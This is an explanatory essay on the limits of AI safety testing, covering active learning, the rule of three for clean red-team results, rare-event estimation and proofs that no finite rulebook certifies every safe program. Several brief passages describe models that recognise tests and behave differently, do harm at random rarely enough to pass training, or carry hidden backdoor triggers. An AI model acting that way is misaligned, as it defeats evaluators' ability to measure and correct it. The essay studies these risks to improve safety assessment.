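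All of this depends on the true rule being on the list. Suppose a fight breaks out whenever Ann and Bob meet, whether or not Cat is there. The first evening looks the same, so the learner removes the same four rules. When all three regulars come in, it wrongly predicts, with complete confidence, that the evening will be quiet.

The number of questions can also be unmanageable. A network with a million 32-bit weights has 2³²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, so a limit of one question fewer than that is useless in practice. Some simple classes also require many questions. Suppose the correct answer is "true" when every member of some unknown subset of n yes/no conditions holds. A learner that may make mistakes can guess "false" when unsure and will make at most n + 1 mistakes, but a learner that must never be wrong may have to ask on the order of 2^(n/2) questions. With 40 conditions, the first learner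 makes at most 41 mistakes, while the second may have to ask roughly a million questions.

### Tanks in the sunshine

Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, saw this framework as a possible way to stop AI systems from acting on a misreading of what people want. They illustrate the problem with a parable about an army network trained to distinguish Soviet from American tanks. All the Soviet tanks in its training photographs stood in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, so the network learned to recognise the weather instead. They call this an inductive ambiguity, because the labels fit more than one idea of what the user meant. A better system would detect that its training data included no Soviet tanks under cloud and ask the user about such cases.

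A learner with "tank type" and "brightness" among its candidate rules would automatically request a label for an American tank in sunshine, because the two rules disagree. But someone has to put both rules on the list. Taylor and colleagues note that efficient methods existed only for simple classes of rules, and that a variant that allows the true rule to be missing from the list could need a number of labels exponential in the number of coordinates, even for linear rules.

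Another option is conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible labels that contains the correct one in, say, 95% of cases. Its guarantee relies on the new examples being interchangeable with the earlier ones. This assumption fails if, for example, a system detects Soviet tanks and the Soviets start to disguise them once they learn of it. Even if the assumption holds, a 5% error rate is too high where a single error could be very harmful.

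Both kinds of learner need continuing feedback. In Arbital's *Handling adversarial errors*, Paul Christiano considers a system that developers train for a month, then freeze and release. Without strong assumptions about the training data, the developers can't guarantee anything about the system's behaviour after release, because the data may have left an important ambiguity unresolved. A frozen system can also make the same mistake repeatedly. The total number of mistakes can be limited only if someone tells the system when it is wrong and the system learns from this.

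Sparse feedback weakens the limit on mistakes. If people review a random 1% of decisions, the system makes about 100 bad decisions, on average, for each one they correct. A guarantee of at most ten corrected mistakes therefore allows about 1,000 bad decisions.

Checking can also miss a single error that makes an answer wrong. Suppose a system must determine whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is odd or even. People ask it the same question about each half of the range, check that the answers are consistent, pick one half at random, and repeat until they reach a single number that they can check by hand. If the system's only false belief is that 1 is prime, its answer about the full range is wrong, but each check has only a 1 in 8,000 chance of reaching the number 1. Christiano's preferred response is to design systems that can tolerate a few errors, even at the worst possible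 moments.

### One new case at a time

Some alignment researchers have asked whether a system could avoid false approvals and still judge cases that people can't label. In their standard example, a diamond is kept in a vault, and people label the easy cases by watching camera footage. A network predicts the footage, and an automatic method then searches inside that network for a way to tell whether the diamond is still there, even in cases that people can't judge. This is called automated ontology identification, where an ontology is the set of concepts that a system uses to describe the world.

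One argument against such methods starts from two desirable guarantees: the resulting classifier never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", and it correctly answers "yes" in at least one case outside the labelled set. We could then add that case to the labelled set and run the method again. Because the added label is correct, both guarantees would still apply. If the true answer is "yes" in 400 of 1,000 possible cases, and people have labelled 50 of those 400, repeating this process would find the rest in at most 350 rounds, so a few easy labels would be enough to settle every difficult case.

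The argument's proponents find this implausible, because extending a concept to strange cases can depend on what people value. If a machine replaced a diamond with its exact mirror image, the owner would still have a diamond. A dog mirrored by surgery would starve because its body could not use ordinary food, even though every organ would look healthy. Labels for ordinary diamonds and dogs contain no information about mirror images. A method that handled both cases correctly would need knowledge of human values that nobody had given it, so the proponents suspect no such method exists, though they did not find a formal proof.

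Critics pointed out that when the number of cases is unlimited, a classifier can keep improving forever without ever covering them all. Suppose a classifier can tell whether a text is about astrology, but only if the text has at most 100,000 characters. If in each round it learned only to ignore one more blank space at the end of a text, it would keep gaining new cases but never be able to judge a text of more than 100,000 characters that ends in a word.

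A more basic objection is that the second guarantee assumes too much. If two possible rules fit all the labels but differ on some case, a classifier that must never wrongly answer "yes" can't answer "yes" there. It can always extend its answers to another case only if the labels and the method's assumptions already exclude every false alternative. When they don't, the elimination algorithm still answers some unlabelled cases, and it is never wrong if the true rule is on its list. But all the remaining rules already agreed on those answers, so adding them to the labelled set removes no rules, and the second round answers the same cases as the first. This seems to rule out iteration as a source of new knowledge, but it leaves open how far a given set of labels and assumptions can extend in a single step.

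One of the proponents replied that this objection would also rule out ordinary machine learning, since labelled photographs of cats and dogs always fit some other distinction too. Ordinary learning avoids the problem by accepting occasional errors, but these accumulate over repeated rounds. If each round has a 0.1% chance of adding a wrong label, 1,000 rounds have a 63% chance of adding at least one, and later rounds will build on it. Requiring several separately trained classifiers to agree would reduce the risk only to the extent that they make different errors.

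Others argued that the classifier could abstain on ambiguous cases, and that a planner could then choose actions whose results are clearly acceptable. This is a reasonable aim, but the classifier still has to identify the ambiguous cases. It should accept a dog that has turned around and abstain on a dog that has been replaced by its mirror image, down to its molecules. Labels from people who have never heard of molecular handedness provide no basis for treating the two differently.

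### Acting only on agreement

Bayesian methods modify the elimination algorithm by giving each hypothesis a probability and lowering it as evidence counts against the hypothesis. One noisy label therefore doesn't eliminate the true hypothesis. A cautious system can then act only when every hypothesis that is still plausible implies that the action is safe.

*SafeCommit* (2026) applies this idea to AI agents that rely on stored information. An agent may take an action only if it is safe in every member of a calibrated set of plausible worlds. Otherwise it gathers evidence about the worlds where the action would be unsafe, or takes a more conservative action. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete an old backup. If a second copy exists in only some of the plausible worlds, the agent should look for that copy first, and keep the backup if it can't find one. The guarantee depends on the quality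 of the set and on correct judgements of what is safe in each world. If the set omits the possibility that the second copy is corrupted, the agent may delete the only usable backup. The work so far consists of the method and a reference implementation, and has not yet been tested with realistic agents.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes a reward-seeking agent that hands control to a human mentor when its expected future reward falls too low. The agent's open-minded prior gives some probability to every environment it can conceive of, so it can't rule out that an event it has never seen will bring the worst possible reward, −L, from then on. Suppose a novel action would probably be worth 1, but has a one in 1,000 chance of leading to −L. If L is 100, the expected value is about 0.9 and the agent acts. If L is 10,000, the expected value is about −9, and the agent defers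 to the mentor if it has no better option. Under the theorem's conditions, the share of time spent deferring shrinks towards zero. The open-minded prior makes it more likely that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, but an ideal version that includes every computable environment is impossible to run.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can abstain but has no mentor to ask for help. The agent begins with a policy that works well on familiar inputs and behaves unpredictably elsewhere. Plaut proves two negative results about the conflict between exploring and staying safe, then gives an algorithm that learns only where it can guarantee that an error would not be catastrophic. In effect, the agent experiments only on inputs that aren't too far from the familiar ones. Like the Lipschitz bounds on error, this kind of guarantee needs a limit on how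 fast the possible harm grows with distance.

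## Can a clean test on finitely many labelled cases rule out harm?

Developers who can't establish such a limit usually rely on testing. They run a system on thousands of cases, have people or another model label each output, and release it if none is labelled harmful. The earlier example of adding a bump to a network showed that a clean result can't rule out harm on untested inputs. But it can provide an easily calculated upper bound on the harm rate.

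Suppose each test case is an independent draw from the distribution that the system will face in use, and each output is harmful with probability p. The chance of n harmless outputs in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. We can reject any value of p that gives a clean test less than a 5% chance. The largest value we can't reject satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

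If 3,000 trials produce no harmful outputs, we can be 95% confident that the harm rate is below about 0.1%. At a billion uses a day, a rate of 0.1% would mean a million harmful outputs a day. Lowering the limit to one a day would take 3 billion clean trials.

The 95% is the chance that the test catches a bad system, not the chance that a system that passes is safe. Suppose 99 of every 100 systems have a harm rate of 0.1% and the other one is harmless. About 5% of the bad systems will pass 3,000 trials, along with all the harmless ones, so roughly 83% of the systems that pass are bad.

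Passing any finite number of trials does not rule out harm. A system with a harm rate of 1/(10n) passes n trials about 90% of the time. For 3,000 trials, that rate is one in 30,000, or about 33,000 harmful outputs in a billion uses. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out that a malicious system could exploit this without recognising tests, by doing harm at random, rarely enough to get through training but often enough to succeed eventually in use.

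Even a negligible harm rate does not rule out harm. If one of the 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images of CIFAR-10's size is harmful, random draws will almost certainly never find it, but a person who has a copy can submit it every day.

### When a clean result is strong evidence

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how large a test must be for a clean result to be worth citing. Kaur works for APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company, but readers can check the main results by hand. At a harm rate of 1%, 299 trials are enough to keep the chance of a clean result below 5%, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is 0.0495. At a harm rate of 0.1%, it takes 2,995 trials. The eight public test suites that Kaur reviewed have between 250 and 2,100 items, so most are large enough for a harm rate of 1%, but none is large enough for 0.1%.

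The table gives the chance that a system produces no harmful outputs in tests of different sizes.

| True harm rate | Harmful outputs in a billion uses | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 million | 0.5% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.01% |
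| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Kaur also calculates how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a system's harm rate is p or half of p. A clean test multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))ⁿ ≈ e^(−np/2).

With 100,000 clean trials and p at 1.4 in 100,000, the exponent is −0.7 and the odds halve. At lower rates the odds fall by less than half, and at one in a million they fall by only 5%. The algebra is correct, but the value of p at which the odds halve depends on the alternative. If the alternative is a system that never does harm, the factor becomes e^(−np) and that value falls to about 0.7 in 100,000.

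How far the odds that the system is unsafe must fall depends on the stakes. If releasing an unsafe system would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and both rates seemed equally likely beforehand, the test has to reduce those odds to 1 to 100. That takes 915 clean trials when p is 1% and 92,097 when p is 0.01%.

One of Kaur's headline claims is that, for a harm rate of 1% and 520 prompts, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed failure. This is weaker than it sounds, because both results are reassuring. A system with a 1% harm rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts, and one with a 0.5% rate between two and three times, so a single failure also favours the safer system. But a single genuine failure is enough to show that harm can't be ruled out, however many other trials are clean.

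Skilled attackers can provide much more evidence per trial than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose a team's attacks succeed against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A fixed test would need about 4,400 clean prompts to do the same if unsafe systems fail on 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05%. Kaur stresses that a trial here is the whole campaign, so an expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the last reply, has run one trial. To know its success rates, the team also has to attack a reference model known to be unsafe, and Kaur found that developers almost never report the success rate of such attacks.

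### A billion hours of flight

Engineers have debated the same question about aircraft software. Software whose failure could crash an airliner was supposed to fail less than once in a billion hours. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli, and separately Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, argued that no feasible amount of testing could demonstrate this. By the rule of three, demonstrating it would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one machine or 340 years on a thousand.

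Littlewood and Strigini also gave a rule of thumb. Someone who begins with no idea of the failure rate, and then sees a system run for t hours without failing, should expect only about an even chance of another t hours without a failure. For separate trials, if every harm rate between 0 and 1 seems equally likely at first, the chance that the next m trials are clean after n clean ones is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

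After 3,000 clean trials, this is 50% for another 3,000 and about three in a million for a billion.

One proposal for reducing the testing is to have separate teams write several versions of the software and let the versions vote. If two versions each fail once in 30,000 hours and their failures are independent, both fail together about once in 900 million hours. Butler and Finelli objected that demonstrating this independence would take as much testing as the voting was meant to avoid.

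AI developers have one advantage over aircraft engineers because they can run millions of test conversations in parallel. But a popular chatbot has far more conversations than an aircraft has flying hours, and its developers have no complete specification of correct behaviour to test against.

### Four ways to lose the guarantee

The rule of three needs independent trials, and test prompts are often variations on a few templates. A common correction divides the number of trials by

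1 + (m − 1)·ρ,

where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. A test of 3,000 prompts then has the weight of about 880, and the limit rises from 0.1% to roughly 0.34%. Kaur treats this as an approximation, because the correction was designed for variances and not for counts of zero.

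Published results often omit the details needed for such a correction. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful ones. Readers therefore can't calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which is the rate that matters to users.

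The test cases must also resemble real use. Kaur compared prompts from two popular safety tests with 9,089 real user queries. By a measure of textual similarity, the test prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. A clean result on these tests therefore doesn't give an upper bound on the harm rate in ordinary use, though the tests may still be useful if their prompts resemble what attackers send.

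If the distance between the test distribution and the distribution in real use is known, a clean test can limit the harm rate in use, as in the earlier bounds for changed distributions. For example, if no event's probability differs by more than one percentage point between the two, 3,000 clean trials limit the harm rate in use to about 1.1%. More testing can't bring that limit below 1%.

Labelling errors also weaken the limit. If a judge recognises each harmful output with probability s, a clean test limits only the rate of recognised harm, so the limit on all harm rises to 3/(s·n). A judge who misses half of the harmful outputs therefore doubles the limit, from 0.1% to 0.2% when n is 3,000. If the judge never recognises some kind of harm, such as a subtle flaw in a chemical procedure, s is zero for that kind and the test gives no limit on it.

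Finally, nobody may choose the inputs or outputs in a way that the test didn't reproduce. Imagine an AI planner that proposes plans at random, of which one in a million is harmful. Suppose also that the harmful plans score higher than all the others, perhaps because they ignore a costly safety rule. A test on 3,000 random plans will almost certainly be clean. If the planner is then used to generate k plans and carry out the one with the highest score, it does harm whenever any of the k is harmful, with probability

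1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^k.

This is 0.1% for a thousand plans and 63% for a million.

Choosing the best of k independent candidate plans can multiply the harm rate by as much as k. After 3,000 clean trials, the upper limit on the harm rate is 0.1% for a single plan, but 100% for the best of 1,000. Developers can restore the guarantee by testing the plans the system chooses, as long as nobody increases k afterwards.

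A clean test on finitely many labelled cases can't rule out harm when users search for harmful inputs. The Alignment Research Center notes that these users may use more resources in their search than the developer's testers did. Once a user publishes a working prompt, others can copy it, so an input that was one in a billion during the test may become common within a day.

Models can also detect some tests and behave differently in them. Whoever trains a model can hide a harmful behaviour in it so that finding the trigger is computationally infeasible.

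### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Most tests record only whether each output was harmful. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues instead estimated the probability that each query produces a harmful output. They then used the ten highest probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set of queries.

Each query has some probability of producing a harmful response. Let Q(n) be the level that this probability exceeds for only one query in n. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions −ln Q(n) shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose a test of 1,000 queries gives Q(100) = 0.000045 and Q(1,000) = 0.0067, so that −ln Q halves from 10 to 5. Extrapolating gives 2.5 for 10,000 queries and 1.25 for 100,000, or probabilities of 0.08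 and 0.29. A developer who had seen no query with even a 1% chance of harm in the test would then expect about one query in 100,000 after release to have a chance of 29% or more.

Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with queries that asked how to make dangerous substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. When the harm was one specific output, the forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 50 on average (1.7 orders of magnitude). They were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. In a smaller experiment that counted any answer containing a key piece of information, the forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 1.5 on average.

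These forecasts cover at most a thousandfold increase in queries and assume that the queries come from the same distribution. They also assume that the worst queries after release fail for the same reasons as the ten worst test queries. If one query in ten million contains a phrase that triggers a separate harmful behaviour, the line fitted to those ten points won't reflect it.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also uses extreme value theory, to forecast the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds a chosen level of risk. For example, if one query in 10,000 exceeds that level, the chance is 63% for a set of 10,000 new queries.

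### Making rare outputs common

Another approach is importance sampling. Researchers change a model so that it produces the harmful output more often, sample from the changed model, and correct for the change. Suppose the original model produces a certain output with probability one in a billion and the changed model with probability one in 100. Each appearance of the output then counts as one ten-millionth of an occurrence. In 10,000 samples the output should appear about 100 times, which gives an estimate of 100 × 10⁻⁷ / 10,000, or one in a billion. Sampling from the original model would take about a billion attempts to see the output once.

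If the output can arise in several ways and the changed model favours only one of them, the others hardly ever appear in the sample. The method's estimate can then be badly wrong, and is usually too low. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, trained the changed model to make the output more likely while limiting how far the model departed from the original.

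The tests covered more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, whose probabilities could be established independently. For one family of events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included. On GPT-2, for events rarer than one in ten million, 95% of estimates were on average within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. The models were small, with 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. The prompt was fixed, so the results concern chance variation in a model's replies, not variation in users' prompts.

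Two other methods from 2026 estimate the probability of a rare event in stages. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, keep the original model but regularly shift effort towards unfinished replies whose internal representations suggest that the event is getting closer. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) splits the probability into a product, so a one-in-a-billion probability might become three successive steps of one in a thousand. It also introduces a scoring method that can penalise underestimates more than overestimates, because an underestimate can hide a real danger.

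### Estimating harm without finding an example

Importance sampling over inputs still has to find inputs that cause the harm. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that this is at least as hard as the search in adversarial training.

 

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on AI alignment theory, wants to estimate the probability of harm from a network's internal structure instead of from test results. Suppose an output counts as catastrophic only if 20 internal features are active at once, and each is active on one input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, and researchers can calculate this without finding a catastrophic input. But if a single cause activates all 20 together, the probability is one in 100. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on how well the researchers understand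 how the features depend on each other.

The Alignment Research Center gives an example of how such a method can fail. A network computes a complicated yes/no function of its input twice and checks whether the two answers match. The answers always match, but a method that models one layer at a time may treat them as independent coin flips and estimate a 50% chance of a match.

The latest result is from Wu, Lecomte and colleagues' *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (May 2026). Their method starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it, tracking averages, how pairs of units vary together, and similar quantities for larger groups. In one test, they estimated how often an output exceeded a threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 ordinary samples. For probabilities of around two in a million, 100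 times lower than one in 5,695, the typical error was under 30%. At such low probabilities, ordinary sampling with the same amount of computation does worse than guessing zero.

This is impressive, but the networks had random weights and inputs drawn at random from a bell curve. Training gives the weights a structure that the method doesn't yet account for, and its guarantees are good only for untrained networks. There is also no formula for the inputs a real chatbot receives. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists a way to handle such real-world distributions as something the programme still needs. Even a perfect version of the method would give a rate of harm under a stated distribution rather than rule harm out.

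### Programs that outlast the test

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, November 2026) considers a gatekeeper who has to decide from the code of an AI-written program whether it may run. The gatekeeper wants a rulebook that approves every safe program and no unsafe one, and that gives finite, machine-checkable evidence for each approval. Pérez-Acle proves that no such rulebook exists if "safe" means that the program never takes a certain forbidden action, however long it runs.

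The proof uses programs that try to solve a puzzle and take the forbidden action only if they succeed. One such program searches for an even number above two that isn't the sum of two primes. It is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so proving it safe would also prove the conjecture.

The paper also states which tests a program can fool:

- A test that runs a program for a fixed number of steps, and approves it if the forbidden action hasn't occurred, will approve some unsafe programs. For example, a program that counts down from 500 before acting takes the forbidden action at step 1,003, so a test of 1,000 steps misses it.
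- A test of whether a program leaks a secret, which compares what the program has published by a fixed step under two values of the secret, will get some programs wrong. It can miss a late leak, or reject a harmless program that publishes the same thing more slowly in one run.
- A test of whether a program always answers, which tries a finite set of inputs, will approve some programs that run forever on an input outside the set.

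The last of these is closest to a test on labelled cases, and its argument resembles the one about the added bump. Both start with a fixed test and then construct a program that fools it. The theorem doesn't imply that a typical program will fool a given test, and the danger comes mainly from programs written to do so. Pérez-Acle found that 1.6% of 2.2 million random programs were unsafe. At the longest program length, a test of eight steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, but a test of 128 steps missed none at any program length.

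The theorem also requires programs that can run without limit. A network that processes an input of fixed size once is a finite system, so in principle someone could check every input. If programs have a time limit, the gatekeeper can judge each one correctly by running it for the full time. Pérez-Acle proves that no method that is always right can be much faster in the worst case, because a program could run the gatekeeper on itself and then do the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicts.

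### What else can support a claim of safety?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It can include evidence that doesn't depend on sampling.

The strongest addition is often a limit on what the system can do. If an agent's account has no permission to delete backups, the agent can't delete them, however unfamiliar its input is. The safety claim then depends on the permission system, which is much simpler than the network, and engineers may be able to verify it formally. They can also run an agent's code in a sandbox that blocks forbidden operations, or accept only programs from a restricted class that they can prove safe. Operating systems already do this for some extensions, though they reject some safe programs as a result. These measures work for actions that engineers can list in advance. They don't help with bad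 advice, because whether advice is harmful depends on what the text means.

A developer can also argue that a system lacks the ability to cause a certain harm. Relevant evidence includes trials that measure how much the model helps people with a dangerous task, studies of its internal workings, and expert judgement. Kaur suggests calculating the most that each kind of evidence could shift the odds, as for clean tests, but leaves this for future work.

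Separate safeguards can reduce the risk further, but how much depends on whether their failures are independent, as it did for aircraft software. Suppose a model produces a harmful output once in 1,000 uses and a filter misses one harmful output in 1,000. Harm gets through once in a million uses if the two failures are unrelated, but once in 1,000 if the filter misses exactly the strange outputs that the model produces when it fails. Confirming the one-in-a-million rate directly would take about 3 million clean trials of the model and filter together.

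Developers can collect some of those trials after release. They might give the system to a small group, monitor it closely, and expand access only if nothing goes wrong. After a million uses without harm, the rule of three puts the harm rate below three in a million for similar uses, provided the monitoring would have caught any harm. This approach is reasonable when people can repair the first failure, but it offers little protection if the first failure is a catastrophe.
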